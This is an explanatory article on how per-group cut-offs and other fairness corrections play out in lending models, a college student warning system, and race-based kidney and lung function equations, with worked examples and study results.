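The cost to the lender is partly deliberate. Under a profit-maximising rule, a lender has little reason to learn to assess a small group accurately, and the group's good borrowers bear the cost of the lender's errors. Hardt and colleagues argue that their rules move this cost to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. If so, offsetting the bias would encourage lenders to remove it. They also advise using their correction only when better features and more data are no longer available.

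Lenders may or may not respond this way. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites research showing that requiring equal impact across groups can leave everyone worse off, including the group the rule is meant to protect, because it reduces what a firm gains by investing in accuracy. That research and the argument above concern different rules. A perfect model satisfies equalized odds but can still violate demographic parity, so a lender has more to gain from accuracy under equalized odds.

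Applicants may respond too. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide how to behave before an algorithm classifies them. Applied to credit, someone might keep up with their bills in the hope of getting a loan later. If a loan is worth r to them and good behaviour costs them c, they behave well when

r × (true positive rate − false positive rate) ≥ c

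In the example above, the difference between the two rates in group A falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If a loan is worth $1,000 to someone in group A, their reward for staying creditworthy drops from $600 to $400. For people in group B, it stays at $400. Equalized odds therefore gives both groups the same incentive, but in this example it does so by weakening group A's.

Equal incentives don't produce equal behaviour if good behaviour is harder for one group. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive, and complying is harder for the second group throughout. The same reward can never make the two groups comply at the same rate, but Penn and Patty prove that a larger reward for the second group can. In lending, that reward might be better loan terms. It is another offset, applied to the consequences of a decision instead of the decision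 itself. The model only fits behaviour that people can still change, not an old default on someone's file.

### When a loan hurts the borrower

A rule that approves more people from a disadvantaged group does not necessarily help them, because borrowers who default end up worse off than before. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean, Hardt and colleagues (2018) built a model to find out when this happens. They assume the bank may use a separate cut-off for each group, but note that such cut-offs may face legal challenges.

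In the model, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score and a borrower who defaults loses 150. Someone who doesn't get a loan keeps the same score. For an applicant whose chance of repaying is ρ, the expected change from getting a loan is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above 2/3. The same calculation works for a whole group. If the bank lends to a share β of the group, and a share R of those borrowers repay, the group's average score changes by

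β × (225R − 150)

ignoring people who are already at the top or bottom of the scale. So the average falls when fewer than two thirds of the group's borrowers repay. In general, if repayment adds g points and default subtracts d, harm begins when R drops below d/(g + d).

Suppose a bank lends to a group of 100 people, starting with the most reliable:

| Loans | Repaid | Share repaid | Change in the group's average score |
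| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 36 | 90% | +21.0 |
| 60 | 51 | 85% | +24.8 |
| 80 | 59 | 74% | +12.8 |
| 100 | 63 | 63% | −8.3 |

If profit alone would lead the bank to make 40 loans, an offset that raises the number to 60 helps the group. At 80 loans the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would without the offset. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. At about 92 loans the average doesn't change, and beyond that it falls, which they call active harm.

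A bank that only maximises profit never causes active harm in this model, because a bank usually loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. If it loses four times as much, it breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%, so everyone it accepts is comfortably above the two thirds at which a loan starts to improve the borrower's score on average. An offset that lowers the cut-off first adds people between 67% and 80%, whose loans lose the bank money but on average improve their scores. It risks active harm when it lowers the cut-off much further.

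How far a bank lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group depends partly on the group's size. Under demographic parity, the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, so it can raise the rate for the disadvantaged group or lower it for the other. If the disadvantaged group is small, lending to more of its members costs the bank less than turning away profitable customers in the larger group. Liu and colleagues prove that if applying the larger group's usual approval rate to the disadvantaged group would lower the disadvantaged group's average score, demographic parity also lowers that score whenever the group is small enough.

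Equal opportunity is often more cautious, but neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity can also lead to too much lending. It can lead to less lending than profit alone would if the bank already approves a larger share of good borrowers in the disadvantaged group than in the other, even though it approves a smaller share of that group overall.

### The simulation with credit scores

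Liu and colleagues ran the model on the same 2003 scores, using only the Black and white groups, which they set at 18% and 82% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation changed that average by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and no rule caused active harm.

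The distribution of scores helps explain why demographic parity required such a low cut-off. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which uses the same Federal Reserve data, almost half of the Black individuals are in the two lowest score classes, while the white population is spread almost evenly across the classes.

These results assume that the bank knows how likely people with a given score are to repay. If it underestimates one group, it lends that group too little, and the offset can be larger before it does harm. The residents with the wrongful 10-point penalty in the earlier example are better borrowers than their scores suggest, so a lower cut-off would mostly give loans to people who can repay. Where the scores are accurate and one group has less money, the same cut-off would give loans to people who are likely to default. An offset is therefore safer when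 it corrects an error in the score than when it compensates for a real difference in circumstances.

Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the equality requirement. A bank could decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then lend to the disadvantaged group as long as each extra loan is expected to raise the borrower's score. With the numbers above, it would stop lending below a repayment chance of two thirds. This avoids overlending, but only if the bank can predict how a loan will affect the borrower.

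### When accepting more applicants pays off later

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapt the same model and reach a more favourable conclusion about fairer lending. They follow applicants who return for a second loan under the same cut-offs, and ask whether a fairer policy that looked costly at first can be better for the lender too in the end.

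A lender can expect to profit from approving an applicant exactly at its break-even point. On average, the first loan neither earns nor loses money. If the applicant repays, they return with a higher score, and the next loan is profitable on average. If they default, the lender turns them down next time and loses nothing more. For example, suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5, so the lender breaks even at a repayment chance of 5/6. If repaying the first loan raises that chance to 90%, the second loan earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. The applicant has a 5/6 chance of getting the second loan, so the lender's expected gain from approving the first is about 0.33.

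The lender therefore gains by setting the cut-off slightly below its break-even point. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when this holds for the disadvantaged group, a lender that gives fairness very little or no weight could always choose a fairer policy that later costs it less and treats the worse-off group no worse.

The proof depends on the lender's definition of fairness. The result holds most easily for the paper's Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which reduces the refusal rate of the worst-off group and never lowers anyone's approval rate. Egalitarian fairness narrows the gap between groups, so it may also mean refusing more people from the better-off group. In that case, the lender benefits overall only if it gains more on one group than it loses on the other. The result also requires that the disadvantaged group does not overtake the other.

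In simulations with 500,000 applicants drawn from the FICO data, 12% of them Black, Rawlsian fairness lowered the cut-off for Black applicants and reduced the lender's later losses, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed near 600. Egalitarian fairness raised the cut-off for white applicants to 700 at one setting, and under this approach the lender did best by giving fairness no weight. Egalitarian fairness, as applied here, aims at demographic parity, the rule that did harm in Liu and colleagues' simulation.

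### Where the two models disagree

The assumptions differ most on how a refusal affects an applicant's credit score. Liu and colleagues leave the score unchanged. They accept that a refusal can lower it slightly, but consider the effect small next to that of a default. In most of their FICO simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues subtract 50 points for a refusal, a third of the penalty for a default, although they set the penalty for a refusal at zero in their description of lending.

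This assumption about refusals largely determines whether a risky loan counts as harmful. If a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged, a loan improves the expected score only when the chance of repayment, ρ, is above 67%. If a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, the loan is the better outcome whenever 225ρ − 150 is greater than −50, which means ρ is above 44%. The penalty does not affect the lender's gain from accepting applicants at its break-even point, as long as the lender counts only profits and losses on loans it makes.

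The benefit of repaying also matters. Valdrighi and colleagues varied it while keeping the penalty for default at 150 points. The table shows how far the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 in each case. The drop is measured at the smallest weight on fairness whose policy was not later beaten by a fairer one. The last two columns give the results of the calculation above for each case.

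| Points gained by repaying | Cut-off falls to about | Loan helps if the chance of repayment is above (refusal costs 0) | Loan helps if the chance of repayment is above (refusal costs 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37.5 | 620 | 80% | 53% |
| 75 | 580 | 67% | 44% |
| 150 | 550 | 50% | 33% |

The lender breaks even at a repayment chance of about 83% in every row. If repaying adds 37.5 points and a refusal subtracts none, the offset can help applicants with an 80% to 83% chance of repaying, and almost nobody else. If repaying adds 150 points, it can help a much wider range of applicants.

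The papers also measure success differently. Liu and colleagues ask whether the group's average score rises. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether the lender loses less and whether it turns away fewer people in the worse-off group the second time. A policy can do well on the second test while lowering the group's average score. Valdrighi and colleagues show this with an extreme case in which scores drop by 150 points after a default and never rise. A lender that judges itself by accuracy, counting a good borrower turned away as a mistake, appears to improve as it accepts more Black applicants who are likely to default. When they default, their scores fall and the lender then correctly refuses them. A lender that counts only profits and losses on its loans sees no such improvement.

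The effect also depends on how far the lender lowers the cut-off. The proof that fairer lending pays off covers small steps below the lender's break-even point, where the first loan costs almost nothing. The harm in Liu and colleagues' simulation came from the large step needed to make approval rates equal. The two results are compatible because a modest offset can help both the lender and the borrowers even where equal approval rates would hurt the borrowers.

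Both models leave out changes in who applies. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* cites later work in which lending policies affect both the demand for loans and the mix of applicants, and in which fixed fairness rules can have unintended long-run effects. An experiment with real borrowers would help settle which assumptions are right, but *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains why researchers rely on simulations instead. To measure long-term harm to a protected group, a lender would have to apply rules it expects to fail, which would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending regulations. Existing credit records can't replace the experiment, because each dataset is a snapshot taken under a single approval rule.

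## Correction tools tested on many datasets and on a student warning system

Free software now lets developers add separate cut-offs for each group to almost any model that scores people, so researchers can test the method on much more than credit scores. Whether it works depends on how far apart the groups were initially, and sometimes on how the researchers measured the gap.

### Large gaps and small ones

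In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the independent researcher Nithin Narla tests ThresholdOptimizer, a tool from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn that chooses a separate cut-off for each group. His eight evaluations cover reoffending, income, bar exam results (twice, with the same records), consumer loans, farm loans, health care use and school maths grades. Each evaluation used two or three common types of model, giving 21 pairs of a model and a domain.

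For each pair, Narla compared the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions, before and after using the tool to target demographic parity.

| Gap before the correction | Pairs | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

If the bar exam records count only once, the first row becomes 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which of the two evaluations is kept.

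Tiny groups explain four of the five failures in the first row. On the COMPAS data about defendants, one model's gap grew from 0.545 to 0.714, but the test set of 1,235 people included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one can only have a rate of 0% or 100%, so a single prediction can determine the whole gap. The gap of 0.714 is five sevenths, which suggests that the seven Asian defendants had either the highest or the lowest rate.

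When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the same model's gap fell from 0.385 to 0.187. All three COMPAS models improved, as did all three models on the census income data, and the number of models that improved rose to 13 of 14. The check excluded only eight COMPAS defendants, but groups this small have too few people to show whether the tool treats them well. The remaining COMPAS gaps were between 0.163 and 0.200, well above the 0.1 that researchers often treat as acceptable.

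The last exception was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, whose gap on the maths grades grew from 0.235 to 0.363. Random forests can nearly memorise the records they learn from, and this one classified every training record correctly. The tool then chose its cut-offs on those same records, where the model's scores were far more extreme than they would be for new students. When Narla chose the cut-offs on a quarter of the records that the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.007. The other types of model improved less with held-out records than without them, so holding records out is not always better.

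The evidence that correction does harm where groups were already nearly equal is weaker. One of the three gaps that widened went from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two were in farm lending, where the groups are types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. The larger of those two increases was from 0.009 to 0.031. It still makes sense to measure the gap before correcting it, because when the gap is close to zero, the error in estimating the cut-offs can easily be larger than the gap.

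### How a loan ratio reached parity

Narla used consumer loan records from Lending Club and grouped borrowers by income. Before the correction, one model predicted default 2.778 times as often in the lowest income quartile as in the highest, although actual defaults were only 1.44 times as common. After the correction, the ratio for predicted defaults was 0.973.

The tool raised the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, twice the actual rate of 20%. If a lender refused everyone the model expected to default, more than a third of the borrowers in each quartile would lose loans that the uncorrected model would have allowed. Someone who saw only the ratio would miss the rise in predicted defaults and think the tool had removed a nearly threefold disparity against poorer borrowers.

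The gap between the highest and lowest quartile rates fell only from 2.4 to 1.8 percentage points. A two-point gap produces a much larger ratio when the rates are around 2% than when they are around 40%. The effect is stronger in farm lending, where the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.653 to 1.042 while the largest gap between business types tripled.

The offset is not the only possible cause of the rise, because the study changed the goal of the decisions at the same time. The uncorrected model predicted default only when it was more likely than not. ThresholdOptimizer chose cut-offs to maximise *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of defaulters and the share of repayers that the model classifies correctly. When 20% of borrowers default, predicting default for someone whose chance of defaulting is p raises the first share in proportion to p/0.2 and lowers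 the second in proportion to (1 − p)/0.8. The prediction improves balanced accuracy when

p/0.2 > (1 − p)/0.8

which means when p is above 0.2. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the new goal alone would lower the cut-off from 50% to 20%, and this could account for much of the rise. Narla did not run the new goal without the fairness constraint, which would have separated the two effects. The same problem affects the study's estimates of how much accuracy the corrections cost.

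### A loss of accuracy in every group

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examined who bears the loss when separate cut-offs for each group make a model less accurate. The study used US census surveys to predict four outcomes, including income and employment, and repeated each test on different years, states and random samples. Cut-offs chosen for equalized odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both across the population and in the combination of race and sex for which the model was least accurate. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points across the population and 3.2 points in that group, so part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from a change in how often the model predicted each outcome.

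The group with the lowest accuracy was often a different one after the correction, so Tomar also tracked each group separately. The group that lost the most accuracy typically lost 7.6 points more than the population as a whole. When a study compares about a dozen small groups, one will do noticeably worse by chance, so this gap alone does not show that the correction concentrated harm on one group. Rerunning the uncorrected model with a different random seed produced a gap of 5.6 points. In balanced accuracy, the gap was 5.6 points with the correction and 6.2 with the rerun.

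Tomar concludes that the correction levels down, with every group losing a similar amount of accuracy. This fits the geometry of equalized odds, but the comparison is stronger evidence against a large extra loss for one group than for equal losses. Lower accuracy doesn't always mean fewer favourable decisions, because some of the new errors may benefit the people affected.

Few organisations would knowingly deploy most of these corrected models. When the cut-offs narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of the original in only 1.7% of cases. One point is the limit in Tomar's own audit rule. An organisation that checks only the gap is at greater risk of deploying such a model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies fairness constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

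### The argument over levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down needs a justification, and that fairness researchers rarely measure or report enough to give one. In their lung cancer example, the extra undiagnosed white patients would look like progress if only the gap between the groups were reported.

They propose *minimum rate constraints* instead. A developer sets the lowest acceptable performance for any group, such as catching at least 85% of future cancers, and raises every group that falls short. A group at 90% stays where it is. The developer might reach the minimum with better data, which could remove the bias, or with a lower cut-off for one group, which would offset it. A lower cut-off also causes more false alarms, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

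Philosophers have debated the same problem for decades. Derek Parfit named the "levelling down objection", the complaint that egalitarians must see something good in a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Gustafsson (2020) points out in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that most egalitarians value people's well-being as well as equality, so they can reply that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall.

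Gustafsson argues that the objection still limits how much inequality can matter, at least on one way of measuring it. To see how such a limit can arise, suppose we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between every pair of people, and one person in a population of 1,000 is one unit better off than everyone else. Lowering that person's well-being by one unit eliminates 999 units of inequality. If this change should never count as an overall improvement, a unit of inequality can matter at most 1/999 as much as a unit of well-being.

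Another reply treats equality as a duty about how institutions behave, whether or not equality makes the outcome better. On this view, a public agency may owe every group the same error rates even if nobody gains from them. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill doubts that the most plausible forms of egalitarianism fit neatly on either side of this division. For O'Neill, where egalitarian principles apply depends on the different ways inequality can be bad.

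That approach suggests judging each case by how the inequality affects people. If a court's risk tool made more mistakes about one group, defendants in that group could reasonably feel that the court took less care over them, and equal error rates might be worth some loss. In cancer screening, withholding diagnoses from one group is very hard to justify. Neither reply is a defence for a developer whose software levelled down only because that was the easiest way to satisfy a constraint.

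### A warning system the college cannot retrain

Many colleges use early warning systems to decide which new students their advisers should contact. They often buy these systems from vendors whose contracts don't let them inspect or retrain the model, so they can't remove a bias from it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such a college can achieve by adjusting the model's predictions.

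A public college in Ontario provided 168,550 records of students entering their first semester, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. The researchers couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had held out of training. The replica may make different errors from the real system, so the exact figures apply only to this test.

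A positive prediction in this study is a prediction that a student will succeed, which the college defines as finishing the programme within the allowed time. Advisers do not contact these students, so a false positive is a student who needed help but was not contacted. A false negative is a student who was doing fine but took up an adviser's time.

The researchers compared six corrections, each of which handles one attribute at a time:

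- GetFair tunes a single cut-off for everyone.
- Decoupled classifiers rescale the scores within each group.
- Reject-option classification reverses uncertain predictions in favour of a group it treats as disadvantaged and against the others.
- Modification with bias scores reverses predictions whose estimated bias exceeds a limit.
- Bias mitigation post-processing uses a second model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some of the most affected ones.
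- Group-balanced conformal prediction, as adapted for the study, gives each group a cut-off that about half its members should pass.

The results for domestic and international students were as follows. "Missed" is the false positive rate, the share of unsuccessful students who the model predicted would succeed.

| Correction | Domestic, predicted to succeed | International, predicted to succeed | Domestic, missed | International, missed | Predictions changed |
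| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 0 |
| GetFair | 79.4% | 91.6% | 49.9% | 56.4% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 0 |
| Reject option | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% | 1,141 |
| Bias scores | 75.6% | 91.2% | 43.8% | 55.1% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% | 706 |
| Conformal prediction | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% | 15,485 |

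Conformal prediction came closest to demographic parity and missed the fewest students who needed help, but it did so by flagging more than half of each group. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues consider this unworkable, since the uncorrected model flagged 8% to 25% of students, depending on the group.

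They use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that make the reported metrics more equal while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. Their clearest example is the bias-score method applied to gender. Before the correction, the model correctly predicted success for 96.6% of the women who succeeded and 93.1% of the men who did. Afterwards, both figures were above 99%, because the model now predicted success for nearly everyone. The share of unsuccessful students it missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. A college that tracked only equal opportunity would see the gap almost disappear, while its advisers would not be alerted to most of the students who needed help.

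No correction clearly helped students whose gender the college had not recorded as male or female. The test set included only 42 of them, too few to measure the errors precisely.

### Corrections aimed at the wrong group

Reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap they were supposed to narrow. As the researchers implemented them, both methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, so they received the favourable corrections, although the model already predicted that 91.6% of them would succeed, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The 16-point gap grew to about 21 points with reject option and 20 with bias mitigation.

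"Favourable" is also misleading here, because a student who needs help gains nothing from a prediction of success. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, with a net shift towards success. The published error rates imply that roughly 580 of those students went on to fail, withdraw or transfer after the correction took them off the advisers' lists.

To test whether the choice of group had caused these results, McConvey and colleagues reran both methods and treated the group with the lowest rate of positive predictions as disadvantaged. Reject option now favoured domestic students and narrowed the gap to 8.6 points. It missed 46.2% of the international students who needed help, down from 56.3%, but the share of domestic students it missed rose from 43.8% to 49.9%. That is about 280 fewer international students missed and 510 more domestic ones. Bias mitigation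 changed no predictions, because the researchers' version could only correct a group that was a numerical minority.

The second rule may also be wrong. The published rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students succeeded, a slightly larger gap than the one in the predictions. McConvey and colleagues could not tell whether bias, admissions or differences in support explained the higher rate of positive predictions. An offset that makes the prediction rates equal could therefore hide a real difference in how many students in each group need help.

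Setting a minimum for the help students receive would give the college a clearer target. Suppose the system had to flag at least 55% of the students in each group who would otherwise not succeed. The uncorrected model already flags 56% of these students in the domestic group but only 44% in the international group, so the college would flag more international students. Both methods did the opposite when they went by group size. Flagging more students would take some extra adviser time, but no student would lose help.

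The college can't remove the cause of the bias itself because the vendor controls the features, the training data and the definition of success, which counts a student who transfers to another college as a failure. McConvey and colleagues recommend that colleges negotiate for information about the training data and features, regular audits, and the right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. Without these, colleges can adjust the predictions or hire more advisers, but they can't find out why the model misses so many of the international students who need help.

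## Race in kidney tests and cost in a hospital risk score

Medicine has a well-documented case of each approach. For about two decades, American laboratories multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by a fixed factor to offset a difference in blood chemistry that nobody had fully explained. In the other case, a hospital risk score underestimated Black patients' need for care. With the vendor's cooperation, which the college in Ontario did not have, researchers removed most of that bias in a test by changing what the score predicted.

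### Why kidney equations included race

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. They can measure it directly by injecting a tracer and timing how fast the body clears it. This is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. High creatinine suggests poor kidney function, but it can also come from large muscles, a high-protein diet or certain drugs.

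Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace the race factor to a 1999 equation. Its developers found that Black patients had higher creatinine than white patients with the same measured GFR, age and sex. An equation that ignored this would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function, so they multiplied those patients' estimates by 1.21. A larger research group, CKD-EPI, published a new equation in 2009 with a factor of 1.159, because measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex.

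The developers of both equations pointed to muscle mass as the likely reason. Mohottige and colleagues object that the studies cited for this in 1999 used convenience samples and poor measures of muscle. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends the explanation with a US national survey in which Black people had 11% more muscle mass on average than white people. Even if the survey is right, the factor raises every Black patient's estimate by the same percentage, even though muscle mass varies widely within each group.

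A more direct test is to add body composition to the equation and see how much of the race factor remains. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* reports that doing this in a large American cohort of kidney patients reduced the correction for ethnicity from 20% to 3.3%. In that cohort, race was mostly a proxy for body composition, which a clinic could measure. The factor also works poorly in other populations, as one would expect of an offset estimated on one mix of people. Mohottige and colleagues cite two groups of Europeans with African ancestry whose kidney function it substantially overestimated.

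### One patient at the transplant threshold

For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

where eGFR is the estimated GFR. The 2021 equation, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives in full, has no race term and slightly different constants:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

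In the United States, patients can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to about 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. Waiting time strongly affects who gets the next kidney. Consider a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6:

| Equation | His eGFR | Creatinine at which he would reach 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, if he is not Black | 18.6 | 3.39 |
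| 2009, if he is Black | 21.5 | 3.83 |
| 2021, whatever his race | 19.7 | 3.56 |

Under the 2009 equation, he can start waiting for a transplant only if he is not Black. The equation multiplies a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, so it reaches 20 when the estimate without that factor is 17.3. If the estimate without the factor falls by two points a year, a Black man starts waiting about 1.4 years later than a non-Black man with identical results.

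### Dropping the factor moves the error

The delay is unjustified only if the factor makes his estimate less accurate. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) checked this against measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. They tested the 2009 equation with its factor, the same equation with the factor deleted (already in use at some hospitals), and a new equation fitted without race (now the 2021 equation). The table shows the median errors, in the same units as GFR.

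| Equation | Black patients | Other patients | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with the factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The factor did overestimate Black patients' kidney function in these data, but deleting it made the equation underestimate their function by a larger amount. Refitting the equation without the factor spread that error over both groups but did not narrow the gap between them. When Inker and colleagues varied the weight of Black participants in the development data from 0 to 100%, this changed how the error was split between the groups, but the gap stayed the same. The credit model that could not use group membership had the same problem with short credit histories.

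Whether the 2021 equation looks fair therefore depends on how one counts errors. By size alone, the median errors for the two groups are nearly equal, at 3.6 and 3.9. If direction also counts, the gap between the groups is more than twice as large as under the 2009 equation. Black patients' median error is about the same size as before, while other patients' has grown by more than three points.

A low estimate of kidney function can bring earlier treatment and an earlier place in the transplant queue, but it can also rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that deleting the race factor would classify 981,038 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. The 2021 equation can delay a diagnosis for patients who are not Black. The man in the example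 would now have to reach a creatinine of 3.56, up from 3.39, to start waiting for a transplant.

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven disputed health algorithms and found that popular ways of making them fairer can worsen outcomes for patients of every race. They would judge each algorithm by what happens to patients. By that standard, a slightly less accurate equation could be better for transplants if it brings more patients to specialists in time, but worse for drug dosing.

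The study is weak evidence about transplants because only 14 of its Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, too few to show precisely how large the errors are near 20. Individual errors also matter more than the group averages suggest. All the creatinine equations gave at least 85% of patients an estimate within 30% of their measured GFR, but for someone with a true GFR of 20, that range runs from 14 to 26.

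### A second blood marker

A blood test for cystatin C could remove much of the problem. The kidneys filter this protein as they do creatinine, but its level depends less on muscle and diet. In a separate study by Hsu and colleagues, estimates based on cystatin C were unbiased in Black participants without a term for race or genetic ancestry, according to HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race*. Inker and colleagues got their most accurate race-free results by combining cystatin C with creatinine. More than 90% of these estimates were within 30% of measured GFR in both groups, and the gap between the groups was smaller than with creatinine alone.

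This is removal because it replaces the input that caused the error. It costs more, though, and few laboratories ran the test routinely when Inker and colleagues published their results. European laboratories have taken a different approach from American ones. Their federation still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black patients, and recommends more use of cystatin C, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes.

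A more accurate estimate may not equalise waiting times. Medical Xpress' *How might eliminating race-based adjustments in estimates of kidney function affect kidney transplant waitlisting?* (2022) reports a preliminary study in which Dr. Ku and colleagues found that the new creatinine equation would give Black and other patients more similar waiting times before dialysis than a cystatin C equation would. One possible reason is that kidney disease often progresses faster in Black patients, which would leave them less time between a GFR of 20 and dialysis. An equation that underestimates their kidney function would restore some of that time, because their estimated GFR would reach 20 sooner. The creatinine equation's error would then offset a difference in how the disease progresses.

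### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, banned race-based equations for transplant purposes from July 27, 2022. But candidates already on the list still had the later start dates that the old equation had given them. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* describes a second policy, which took effect on January 5, 2023. It gave transplant programmes a year to identify Black candidates who would have qualified sooner under a race-free equation and apply to backdate their waiting time.

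HealthDay (2026), summarising a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, reports that 21,119 candidates had regained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The start of the policy coincided with a rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The rate then declined slowly, at the same pace as for everyone else.

The study found no significant change in the transplant rate for other candidates, even though donated kidneys are scarce and Black candidates received more of them. It estimated a rise of 0.6 per 1,000 listings. Black people made up 31% of the candidates, so the rate for the others would have dropped by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 if every extra kidney had otherwise gone to them. ConsultantLive also reports that transplants from deceased donors did not change significantly for candidates of other races. These results count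 against a large loss, but the study compared trends before and after the policy, so a change in the supply of kidneys could have hidden a small loss.

The policy corrected individual records, which made it precise but left many people out. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covered 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Of these, 109 regained waiting time, while 104 had no suitable laboratory records from the years in question. The others had left the list, received a kidney or died. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings gained waiting time in the first year, according to CU Anschutz, although some of the rest had probably lost no time to begin with.

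A flat credit of 1.7 years for every Black candidate would have reached the 104 patients without records. It would also have given time to people whom the factor had never delayed, and too little to those it had delayed most. At that centre, individual corrections ranged from one month to 21 years. Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, notes that some transplant centres have also applied the policy more consistently than others.

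Backdating relies on a race-free equation, which may also have errors. The 2021 equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function on average. If it also does so near the threshold, some candidates have regained more waiting time than their measured GFR would have justified.

### Lung tests without race

Lung function tests used race in a similar way. A machine measures how much air a patient can blow out, and software compares the result with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. The older equations used lower reference values for Black people, so a Black patient with the same result as a white patient could be rated as less impaired.

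*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* recalculated past results with newer equations that ignore race. Among the patients tested, the rated severity of disease rose for 22.8% of Black patients and fell for 19.3% of white patients, and almost no ratings in either group moved the other way. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found the same pattern at a safety-net clinic, where Hispanic patients also received more normal results.

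Who gains is less clear. A more severe rating can give a patient access to specialists, and The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the race adjustment made it harder for Black patients to join the transplant list. But a severe rating can disqualify someone from surgery or a job. White patients whose rating improves can lose access to specialists but become eligible for surgery or a job.

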